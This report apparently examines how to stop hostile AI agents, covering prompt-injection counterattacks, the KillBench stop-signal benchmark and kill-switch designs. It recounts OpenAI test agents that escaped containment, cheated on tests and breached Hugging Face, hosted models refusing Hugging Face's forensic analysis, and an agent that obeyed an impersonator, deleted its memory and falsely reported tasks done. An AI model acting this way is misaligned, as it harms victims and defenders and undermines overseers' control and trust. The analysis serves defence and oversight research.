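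An independent body oversees both powers. Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025) calls it the Cyber Communications Oversight Committee. According to Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber actions*, the government needs the committee's approval before it can acquire and analyse data or disable a hostile server. In the US programme, by contrast, the officials who approve an operation work for the departments that run it, although an operation that affects Americans may also need a judge's permission.

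Independence matters more when the power is preventive, because the committee has to judge a prediction rather than evidence of what the server did in an attack. If the police disable the server and no attack follows, it is hard to tell whether they prevented one or were mistaken. Neither country's approval process gives a say to the country where the server is located. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* lists possible international repercussions among the concerns about Japan's law.

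### Text that disrupts attacking agents

If the attacker is an AI agent, a defender may be able to stop it without entering anyone's computer. An agent built on a language model reads what it finds on the system it is attacking, and it may mistake text there for instructions. Hackers exploit this weakness to hijack other people's agents, an attack known as prompt injection. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) proposed a system called Mantis that uses prompt injection for defence. When an attacking agent probes the defender's system, Mantis inserts text into the replies that is meant to waste the attacker's effort or, more aggressively, to make the agent compromise its operator's own machine.

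Wasting an agent's time on the defender's own system is much like using any other decoy, but turning the agent against its operator is closer to hacking back, even if the defender never connects to the operator's machine. US law forbids knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" in order to cause damage, and planted text is arguably information. The operator may also be innocent if a hacker hijacked the agent for the attack.

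Researchers have since measured how often planted text makes agents halt, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that agents can carry out a real attack. How long the defence will keep working is less certain. As *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* acknowledges, it depends largely on whether attackers can modify their models to resist planted text. Attackers could also have people supervise their agents, but that would help the defender by making attacks slower and more expensive. AI developers are trying to make their models ignore planted instructions, because such instructions also endanger people who use agents for ordinary work. If they succeed, attackers who use those models will benefit too.

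## How Hugging Face stopped another company's agents

Hugging Face stopped the agents that entered its systems in July 2026 mainly by cutting off their access. It didn't know at the time whose agents they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards so that the test, called ExploitGym, would show their full ability. It ran them in an environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

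*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible test tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the test answers, but METR, which could read their reasoning, found that they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

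Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13, according to its technical timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The agents spent the first two days mostly preparing and got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running commands on one server to having administrative control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They copied credentials and private code, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Most of their actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

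### What ended the intrusion

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI staff trace suspicious network activity to the test and advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline, and resumes such tests two days later |
| July 11 | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment |
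| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest, and the last recorded action is at 14:14 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test |
| July 20 | OpenAI learns that its agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and link related ones. The system didn't work quickly. Several security tools picked up signs of the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority, according to the IT company noze's summary of the later timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents did most of their damage over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

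After discovering the attack, Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Rob T. Lee, formerly of the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, writes that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware. Hugging Face therefore bore most of the burden of stopping the agents, unlike Google when it suspended Railway's account.

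Hugging Face's timeline puts the agents' last action after its security team had cut network access. METR's reading of the agents' transcripts supports this. Some of the agents still running noted that their credentials had stopped working, and one decided to wait until a service recovered. But METR also found that a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running about a day and a half earlier. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. OpenAI's report, published the same day as METR's, doesn't explain the mass exit or the end of the attack. The exit was probably not a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until eight days later.

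The mass exit weakened the attack but didn't end it. By noze's daily figures, more than a quarter of the recovered actions took place on July 12 and 13, when the agents joined Hugging Face's private network and downloaded source code. The lockout best explains why they then stopped.

Stopping the agents protected only Hugging Face, however. OpenAI's tests continued, and on July 19 agents in a later run used keys that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrative control of one of OpenAI's own servers.

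### How the companies found out

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it had told the police but didn't know which model was behind the attack. According to OpenAI's report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to July 16. Either way, Hugging Face and OpenAI, which owned the attacking model, were in contact for several days before either realised they were investigating the same incident.

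On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because the attacker had stolen them, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and a shared log might have helped them put it together sooner.

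### Who could have stopped the agents

| Party | What it could stop | What it knew | Its right to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The agents' access to its systems | From about July 13, that AI agents were attacking it, but not whose they were | Full authority over its own systems, none over the agents |
| Modal and its customer | The rented machine the agents worked from | Possibly nothing until Hugging Face called | The customer ran the application, and Modal's contract presumably let it act too |
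| OpenAI | The agents themselves | From June 27, that agents in the test were misusing an internal server | Full authority, as the agents' principal |
| Providers of hosted models | Anyone's use of their models, including a defender's | Only what the requests contained | Presumably their terms of service |

The agents attacked Hugging Face from an online application they had taken over. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a third company that rents out computing power, and it ran code submitted by anyone, without requiring a login. Modal says that its platform was not compromised and that no other customer was affected. Since the application existed to run strangers' code, the agents' activity may not have looked unusual. On July 13, Hugging Face contacted Modal to have the agents shut out.

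Hugging Face also retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine during what it called a "counter-intervention". It's unclear from the passage Schneier quotes whether Modal or its customer handed them over. If Hugging Face accessed the machine without permission, it could have broken the law that bars victims from hacking back.

OpenAI was best placed to stop the agents. On June 27, its staff knew that agents in the test were using an internal server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. On July 5, they found that agents had gained administrative control of that server. The staff took it offline, replaced it and fixed the flaw. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were, and the tests resumed on July 7.

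The owner of a test loses some time and computing power by pausing it, so under the threshold formula even weak evidence of serious harm would have justified a pause. On June 27, though, the visible risk was to OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face had no part in deciding whether to pause the test, even though it had a great deal to lose. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

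OpenAI was slow to stop the agents even after it decided to. On July 19, its monitoring raised an alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying machine. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that everything running on that family of research models was shut down, but on July 29 it found one more version still in use.

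### When hosted models refuse a defender

Hugging Face first tried to work out what the agents had done by giving its logs to leading language models that run on their providers' computers. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

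Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

The refusals were false stops that affected defensive work. A company can only revoke a particular credential if it knows that someone has stolen it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the full analysis. Hugging Face reduced the risk of missing stolen credentials by also replacing others as a precaution, and its disclosure doesn't suggest that the refusals delayed the lockout. A company without the staff or hardware to run a large model itself could have fared much worse.

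The attacking agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, because OpenAI had switched them off for a test. Another company's filters then delayed Hugging Face, the victim of that test. Neither decision was unreasonable by itself. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and a provider that accepted anyone's claim to be a defender would soon be helping attackers.

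Providers could instead check defenders in advance and loosen the filters for those who pass. METR's investigators had a similar arrangement. OpenAI's filters got in the way of their analysis too, but OpenAI was cooperating with them and gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. Hugging Face, however, was dealing with an emergency and needed an answer at once.

Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, argues in his SANS piece that defenders should test an open-weight model before they need one rather than rely on exceptions. This is good advice for companies that can afford it, since no provider can then refuse them in the middle of an attack. But attackers can download the same models, and smaller companies may still depend on a provider's exception. For them, it matters that the provider grants it before an attack starts.

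### Would a right to disable the agents have helped?

Even if Hugging Face had had a legal right to disable any agent that attacked it, wherever the agent was running, this would have made no difference until about July 13, because Hugging Face hadn't recognised the attack. By then the agents had been running commands on its servers for almost two days, and many of them had already stopped.

Once Hugging Face knew about the attack, it could have traced the agents to the machine at Modal. Disabling that machine would have taken down an application whose owner had been careless but had attacked nobody, and the agents would have kept running at OpenAI. They already had another way onto the internet, and according to METR they used the machine at Modal because it was more convenient. Hugging Face asked Modal to shut them out, so a right to act directly would have saved at most the time Modal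 took to respond.

A right to stop the agents at OpenAI would have been more valuable, because it could have ended the attack on Hugging Face and prevented the damage at OpenAI on July 19. But Hugging Face needed to know whose agents they were more than it needed a legal right to stop them. It didn't learn that they were OpenAI's until July 20, a week after it had locked them out. If it had known on July 13, a phone call would probably have been enough. OpenAI had good reason to stop agents that were also attacking its own systems, and on July 20 it blocked the test from running at all.

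The argument for giving an outsider such a right is stronger in the case of June 27, when OpenAI's staff saw evidence of trouble and let the test continue. An outsider who cared about harm to other companies might have insisted on a pause. Hugging Face couldn't have, because the evidence was inside OpenAI. Only someone with access to OpenAI's monitoring, such as an independent evaluator or a regulator, could have used the right in time.

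### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August report describes new monitors that check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to a page.

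This reverses the default on June 27, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI judged this after it knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt tests across the company. By November it had a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its frontier training now also runs without live internet access.

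The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. Under the August targets, staff could still take about an hour to receive an alert and decide what to do, which would be nearly all of the delay. That is a large improvement on the five and a half hours of July 19. A halt also doesn't remove what agents have left behind, such as stolen keys or programs running on other people's machines. Hugging Face would still have had to revoke its credentials and rebuild its servers.

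Only OpenAI can order a halt. Its August report mentions notifying affected parties, but gives them no way to request a halt and no right to demand one.

### California's suit

In August, Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet. Its author, Robert Morris, was convicted under that law. But Morris had released his program onto other people's computers on purpose. OpenAI had tried to contain its agents, so it would be harder to prove that the company intended to access Hugging Face's systems.

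California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The warnings of June 27 and July 5 are likely to matter to the case because they bear on what OpenAI could have foreseen. OpenAI can answer that both warnings seemed to concern its own network, and that it fixed the flaw it found before resuming testing.

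A win for California would give AI companies a financial reason to consider other people's losses when deciding whether to stop a test, but it wouldn't let future victims halt anyone's agents.

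## Stop signals addressed to someone else's agent

Hugging Face had no access to the models or servers behind the agents that attacked it, but it controlled much of what those agents read. A website's operator could put a stop message in its pages in the hope that a visiting agent will mistake it for an instruction. This message is simpler than the text Mantis plants, because it only has to make the agent give up its task.

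*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KillBench, a benchmark that measures how often stop signals halt someone else's agent. The paper's best signals halted nearly all agents running on some models but few running on others. They also stopped most harmless agents.

### How the test works

KillBench runs agents on seven test websites that are cut off from real services. Five of its eight harmful scenarios come from an earlier benchmark, SafeArena, and cover bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation. Lee and colleagues added three milder ones, in which the agent collects personal data, writes socially divisive content or scans a site for security flaws.

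Models often refuse blunt harmful requests before reaching a page with a stop signal, so the signal's effect can't be measured. Lee and colleagues therefore rephrased each request in ten ways known to get around models' safeguards. The SafeArena scenarios have five requests each, for a total of 250 items, and the new scenarios have ten each, for another 300. A further 250 harmless tasks test how a signal affects an agent that doesn't need to be stopped.

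The benchmark uses four kinds of agent:

- The default agent reads web pages as text.
- The multimodal agent also sees them as images.
- The bypass agent has standing instructions to ignore any stop signal in a page.
- The uncensored agent runs on a version of the Qwen3.5 model without its safety training.

Each of the first three ran on four models in turn (GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4), so there are 13 combinations in all. Lee and colleagues tried four signals on each:

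- A fake system order imitates a command from the platform that runs the agent.
- A legal notice, in plain prose, cites real laws against unauthorised access.
- A computed string looks like gibberish. An optimisation program found it by searching for characters that made a small model refuse requests.
- AutoGuard is a text meant to lead the model to conclude that its task is illegitimate.

To produce AutoGuard, one language model wrote candidate texts, an agent ran against each, and another model scored the result so the first could improve its draft. A selection algorithm then tested the 100 resulting candidates on several models and kept the one that worked most widely. None of those models appears in the benchmark. The search used only the three new scenarios, so the results on the other five show how well the text works on tasks it wasn't designed for.

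### Why every agent saw the signal

A stop signal can fail because the agent never reads it, or because the agent reads it and carries on. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure only the second failure. They put the signal in the second page of every run and used the same software each time to convert pages for the model, so any agent that didn't refuse the task at the start saw the signal.

On a real site, an agent might never visit the page containing the stop signal. It might work from screenshots that don't show the hidden text, or drop the text because the page is too long. If a signal halts 74% of the agents that read it but only 60% read it, it halts about 44% overall. KillBench's rates are therefore upper bounds on how often the same signals would halt agents in practice.

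### Three measures

Each harmful run ends in one of four ways. The agent refuses before it sees the signal, stops as soon as it sees it, stops later after doing part of the task, or never stops. The halt rate counts only the agents that stop as soon as they see the signal:

halt rate = runs that stop on seeing the signal / all harmful runs

This understates the effect of a signal on a model that often refuses by itself, because fewer of its runs get as far as the signal. The conditional halt rate corrects for that:

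conditional halt rate = halt rate / (1 − share of runs refused before the signal)

AutoGuard halted 62.75% of the default agent's runs on GPT-5.2. The model refused another 24.18% before encountering it, so AutoGuard halted about 83% of the remaining runs (62.75 / 75.82).

The third measure sets the damage to harmless agents against the harmful ones halted:

cost per kill = (harmless success rate without the signal − success rate with it) / halt rate

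A cost per kill of 1 means a signal lowers the success rate on harmless runs by one percentage point for every percentage point of harmful runs it halts.

### Results by model and signal

The table gives conditional halt rates for the default agent, with the average over all 13 combinations in the last column.

| Signal | GPT-5.2 | Grok-4.3 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
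| Fake system order | 97% | 89% | 45% | 20% | 46% |
| AutoGuard | 83% | 74% | 48% | 22% | 47% |
| Legal notice | 73% | 28% | 14% | 3% | 23% |
| Computed string | 11% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 4% |

Whether an agent stops depends about as much on its model as on the signal. A site that used the fake system order would stop nearly every default agent running on GPT-5.2 but only a fifth of those running on Gemma 4. The site usually couldn't tell which model a visitor was using. The type of harmful task made less difference, with conditional rates, averaged over all the signals, ranging from 26% for misinformation to 35% for collecting personal data.

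The multimodal agent was the easiest to stop. AutoGuard halted 98% of its Grok-4.3 runs that reached the signal. The bypass agent was much harder to stop. Averaged over the four models, its standing instructions cut AutoGuard's halt rate among such runs from 57% to 16%, and the fake system order's from 63% to 8%. An operator who expects stop signals can therefore defeat most of them by adding text to the agent's instructions.

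Removing a model's safety training had a less predictable effect. AutoGuard still halted 39% of the uncensored agent's runs and the fake system order 36%, but the legal notice halted almost none. Lee and colleagues suggest that the notice works only on models trained to respect the law, while the other two resemble instructions from a developer, which the uncensored model still tends to follow. The computed string did badly everywhere, halting only about 14% of runs even on the small model it was designed for. A defender also wouldn't normally know which model to design it for.

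For GPT-5.2, the conditional rate overstates how much a signal adds. With no signal, the model completed only 38% of the harmful tasks, because it refused the rest. AutoGuard lowered that to 12% for the default agent. On Grok-4.3 the drop was much larger, from 93% to 23%. Qwen3.6 completed 61% of the tasks with no signal but 91% with the computed string. A gap that large over 550 tasks is very unlikely to be chance, so either the string made the model less likely to refuse or something else differed between the runs.

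Lee and colleagues ran each combination once. They also measured whether the agent stopped, which isn't the same as whether it did harm. An agent that carried on may have failed at its task anyway, perhaps because the signal confused it.

### What happened to harmless agents

The harmless tasks ran only on GPT-5.2. Without a signal, the agent completed 78.7% of them.

| Signal | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful runs halted | Cost per kill |
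|---|---|---|---|
| Fake system order | 0.8% | 52.9% | 1.47 |
| AutoGuard | 22.0% | 50.0% | 1.13 |
| Legal notice | 1.6% | 31.9% | 2.42 |
| Computed string | 48.4% | 6.1% | 4.95 |

Every signal disrupted harmless agents. The computed string did the least damage to them, but it also halted very few harmful ones. AutoGuard did the least damage to harmless agents for each harmful agent it halted, probably because it gives the model a reason to judge its task illegitimate as well as an order to stop. Even so, it reduced harmless agents' successes by nearly three quarters.

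Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many visiting agents are harmful. Let *q* be their share, *H* the harm that one halt prevents, and *C* the loss when a harmless task fails. Ignoring other costs, a signal pays when

*q* / (1 − *q*) > cost per kill × *C* / *H*

If one visiting agent in a thousand is harmful, AutoGuard is worth using only if *H* is more than about 1,130 times *C*. That could be true of a page that controls bank transfers, but it is very unlikely for a shop's product listings. The figure is rough because the halt rates in the table are averages across three kinds of agent, including the bypass agent.

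Lee and colleagues suggest putting signals only where harm is concentrated, such as payment pages, account settings and bulk downloads. This raises *q* and leaves harmless agents alone on the rest of the site. A better signal would stop an agent only if its task were harmful, but nobody in this test had one.

The label "harmless" needs qualifying for the legal notice, which forbids all automated visitors. An agent that leaves is doing what the site's owner asked, so the owner may not consider this a false stop. But the agent's principal loses the whole task, including any part that didn't involve the site.

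### An agent that obeyed a stranger

If a stop signal works on other people's agents, anyone who can get text in front of those agents can use it. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to break a small group of agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and had administrative control over it. The other researchers had no such authority but could message the agents on Discord, a chat service.

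A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected the impersonation by checking the account's permanent identification number. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and relied on the name and the tone of the messages. Ash complied with an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access.

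In another case, the person making demands didn't pretend to be the owner. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash offered to remove the name, which would have resolved the complaint. The researcher rejected each offer and demanded more, until Ash agreed to leave the server and told other users it would no longer respond. Ash stayed only because its owner stepped in. The complaint was genuine, but it didn't justify shutting the agent out of everyone else's conversations.

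These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and in other tests an agent rejected messages with fake administrator tags. The setup also went against the software's security advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. But operators can't always follow that advice when an agent's job includes dealing with people from other organisations.

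### The dilemma

Anyone can disable an agent that obeys every stop message. A shop could put a stop message in a review on a rival's site, and shopping agents might then abandon their purchases there. But if an agent obeys only its owner, whoever it is harming can't stop it without finding the owner and persuading them to act.

AI developers are pushing agents towards the second position, because the weakness these signals rely on also lets hackers hijack agents. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a stop signal would have to work despite defences against hijacking.

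As a compromise between the two positions, an agent could treat a stranger's message as evidence of a problem, pause whatever affects the sender, and ask its owner what to do. A pause is less disruptive than abandoning the task, so weaker evidence can justify it. The agent could also obey a message only on matters the sender has authority over. A website, for example, can reasonably tell an agent to leave its pages, but not to drop its work elsewhere. Both measures reduce the damage from a false message, but they don't help when the owner wants the harm to continue. A stranger could also keep an agent paused for a long time by sending enough messages.

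### What an authenticated stop order needs

Another answer is to make agents obey stop orders only from senders who can prove their identity. Perez concludes from the impersonation case that stop orders need clear rules about who may give them and a reliable way to check that an order came from someone allowed to give it.

Digital signatures can verify who sent a stop order, as they could for ambulances that claim priority at an intersection. The signed order should name the agent and the task, and carry a unique number or an expiry time so that nobody can reuse it. Conventional software should check the signature, because a language model may judge a message by how official it looks. Perez points out that a model's output becomes an action only when the surrounding program executes it. That program can therefore enforce a valid stop whatever the model produces, for example by revoking the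 agent's credentials.

A valid signature doesn't establish that the sender has the right to stop the agent. A2A, a protocol through which agents from different organisations give each other work, has a command for cancelling a task. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), version 1.0 of the protocol requires the receiving agent to check that the caller is authorised before it cancels the task or reveals that the task exists. Ghumare (2026) adds in *A2A v1.0* that knowing a task's ID should not be enough to access it.

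A stranger with a borrowed display name should fail this check, but a victim of the agent would fail it too. A company under attack from an A2A agent usually isn't a party to the agent's task, so it has no right to cancel the task and might not know the task exists. To stop the agent, the company would need authority from another source. The agent's principal could grant that authority in advance, for instance by promising to pause any task that an identified organisation reports as an attack on its systems, or a law could require this. Signed orders would make such a promise less risky, since the principal could hold a sender responsible for a false report.

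Organisations would also have to agree on whose keys to trust. A signature on an A2A agent's published description shows that nobody has altered it, but Ghumare notes that the reader must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. A draft framework submitted to the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, proposes a way for agents in different organisations to establish trust, prove their identity and delegate authority, but it has not been adopted as a standard.

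The victim must also know where to send the order. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents it was locking out, so it would have had nowhere to send a signed order. An agent would have to carry identification that a victim could read, but an agent that has escaped its test environment may not present any.

Even a valid order that reaches the right address may not stop everything. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, distinguishes between sending an order, receiving it, applying it and observing that the activity has stopped. Evidence of one step doesn't prove the next. If an order must reach several programs, each needs its own confirmation, and silence from one doesn't prove that the order failed to arrive. The draft doesn't specify how to authenticate the sender.

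When a researcher asked Ash, one of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested, to monitor a file, Ash started two background scripts that would run indefinitely and reported that the setup was complete. Stopping Ash's conversation wouldn't necessarily have stopped the scripts. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. A victim should therefore want confirmation from someone other than the agent. Abak would require any observer described as independent to be independent of both the sender and the program that applies the order.

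Authenticated orders work only if the agent's principal installs the software that obeys them. They would suit a company like OpenAI, which had no wish to attack Hugging Face and would probably have honoured a stop order it could verify. Someone who builds an agent to do harm will leave the software out. A defender could still try to stop such an agent with planted text, but the builder can instruct the agent to ignore it. With such instructions in place, even AutoGuard halted only about one in six of the runs that reached it.

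## Kill switches in agent platforms and in law

A signed stop order works only if the agent's software obeys it. A kill switch, which ends a particular system's activity on command, can avoid this problem by taking away something the agent needs, such as the computer its program runs on, the model that makes its decisions, the credentials for its accounts, or its network connection. Different companies usually control these, so each can stop part of somebody else's agent.

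### Stopping an agent from outside

There are four common ways to stop an agent built on a language model without its cooperation:

| Stop | Who can usually do it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| End the program | The business that deploys the agent, or its cloud provider | Sub-agents on other machines, or a new copy that someone starts elsewhere |
| Cut off the model | The model's provider | Actions the program has already started |
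| Revoke credentials, such as access keys | Whoever issued them | The program, which may try another tool or another key |
| Isolate the network | Whoever runs the machine or the network | The program, which can still reach anything inside the isolated area |

Perez adds two deeper points of control, the chips and the power supply. But even cutting the power doesn't recall the messages an agent has sent or cancel the orders it has placed, and it may destroy the logs that investigators need.

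A kill switch should also be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can change its own permissions may be able to undo the stop. Some vendors say they now offer this. In September 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA launched a platform that runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, restarting a sandbox cancels the agent's old credentials, and deleting one prevents a frozen agent from resuming. NVIDIA also claims that separate hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave the sandbox. That speed is useful only if the hardware detects the attempt, and the claim doesn't cover how often the hardware would quarantine a harmless agent.

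Other controls leave the decision to a person. Salesforce has connected NVIDIA's software to the messaging service Slack so staff can watch an agent and approve or reject its requests for more permissions. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, and staff who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed it. They also recommend inserting known bad actions into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

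An operator can first slow an agent's use of tools, then pause it, then cut it off from sensitive systems, and end it only if those steps fail. The operator can also redirect the agent to a different plan. Weaker evidence can justify the milder steps. Some designs group an agent's actions so that the operator can reverse them together, which helps with database changes but not with a payment that has reached another company.

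### Following one revocation

Many agents start other agents to do parts of a task. Alan Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that stopping an agent may therefore require action against each of its sub-agents. Finding them all can be slow, particularly if they run on several companies' machines.

Blycha and colleagues propose a system called AULA (Autonomy Under Law Architecture) that would stop AI agents through their credentials. Every agent would have a credential that traces back to an identified person or company. An agent that started a sub-agent would give it a credential derived from its own, with no wider permissions. Each agent would also have a checkpoint, separate software that must approve an action before the agent takes it.

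Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent starts a freight agent, which books trucks through a carrier's agent. At 10:00 the retailer discovers that the purchasing agent is ordering the wrong goods, and revokes its credential. Under AULA, the following would happen:

1. The retailer's control system sends the revocation to the purchasing agent's checkpoint, which refuses all further actions.
2. The freight agent's credential becomes invalid too, because it derives from the purchasing agent's.
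3. The revocation reaches the carrier's checkpoint, which refuses any new booking from the freight agent.
4. A public register records that the purchasing agent no longer has authority to act.

The retailer doesn't need to find the freight agent or even know that it exists. The carrier could also help start this process, because the two companies' contract can make a breach of its terms a reason for revocation. The contract can also give the retailer time to fix the problem first, or provide for narrower permissions instead of a full stop. The carrier would then have some power over the retailer's agent, with the retailer's consent.

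### How a sub-agent can survive

The revocation may reach the carrier late. If the carrier's connection is down at 10:00, its checkpoint can still compare the freight agent's credential with stored records, and the credential will look valid until it expires. If the retailer's system issued a 15-minute credential at 9:55, the carrier could accept the agent's bookings until 10:10.

Shorter-lived credentials reduce this gap. If no revocation gets through, a credential that lasts a day works for another 12 hours on average after someone tries to revoke it, while one that lasts ten minutes works for another five minutes. But an agent with ten-minute credentials must renew them 144 times a day. If the issuer's system went down for longer than ten minutes, every agent that relied on it would lose its authority, even if it was behaving well. Reid and colleagues note that short-lived credentials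 are a poor fit for long-running agents.

The retailer may have to pay for the bookings made in the gap. In common-law countries such as England and Australia, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith, without knowing that the agent's authority has ended. This rule developed for human agents. Blycha and colleagues suggest that companies agree by contract that a recorded revocation counts as notice, and decide in advance who bears losses incurred before the revocation is recorded.

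An agent may also fail to check whether its authority has changed. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who mistakenly authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The seller isn't at fault, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit before each important action would have prevented this.

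A sub-agent can also lose its authority and keep running. In the freight example, the carrier's checkpoint would refuse the freight agent, but the agent could still log in to an ordinary website with a separate password. To stop such sub-agents, Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent send its sub-agents a shutdown message when it shuts down. An agent that crashes may never send that message, so they also recommend that each sub-agent have a fixed lifespan and that the platform cap the number running at once.

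The hardest sub-agent to stop is one that an agent creates outside the rules, because it has no derived credential to revoke. Blycha and colleagues propose that companies refuse to deal with any unregistered agent, which would limit what it could buy or book. They acknowledge that someone could still copy an openly available model onto hardware outside the system, and they cite October 2026 research from Anthropic suggesting that models may be able to replicate without access to a data centre. AULA would therefore do more to protect its members from an unregistered copy than to stop the copy. It is still a design, without a detailed protocol or tests of how well it works.

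Some researchers would extend expiry to hardware, using AI chips that stop working unless their manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their authorisation. Letting the authorisation lapse could stop an unregistered copy running on such chips, but it would also stop everything else running on them. Perez points out that the scheme's value depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence.

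### Circuit breakers in a shared marketplace

Organisations that run agents in the same marketplace can agree to let its operator slow or stop any agent. Limits on each agent may not be enough to prevent overload. Suppose 500 agents are each allowed to send a supplier's ordering system ten requests a minute, but the system can handle only 3,000 a minute. If every agent uses its full allowance, the system receives 5,000 requests a minute and may fail, although no agent has broken a rule.

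For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend circuit breakers that respond to total activity, much as exchanges halt trading when an index falls. The operator would first limit how often agents can act and pause the whole marketplace only if the problem got worse. In the example, a limit of six requests a minute per agent would be enough.

They describe two other uses. In an energy market, a small price cut by one seller could lead thousands of customers' agents to switch to that seller at once. If the seller then raised its price, the agents might all move to the next seller, and so on. A pause would interrupt this cycle, and a compulsory delay before each switch might prevent it. The second use is to stop price collusion. Sellers' agents may learn, without communicating, that undercutting each other leaves them all worse off. Software that monitors the whole market could suspend agents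 whose prices rise together. But prices also rise together when every seller's costs go up, so this trigger would sometimes suspend agents that were competing fairly.

Exchanges publish their thresholds, whereas Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the triggers of breakers that protect a shared resource, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But hidden triggers also prevent a firm from checking whether the operator had good reason to pause the firm's agents, which matters most when the operator runs competing agents of its own.

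There is some evidence that agents need shared limits of this kind. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a capacity to absorb pollution. Under neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. A marketplace would still have to find thresholds that stop damage without frequently halting harmless activity.

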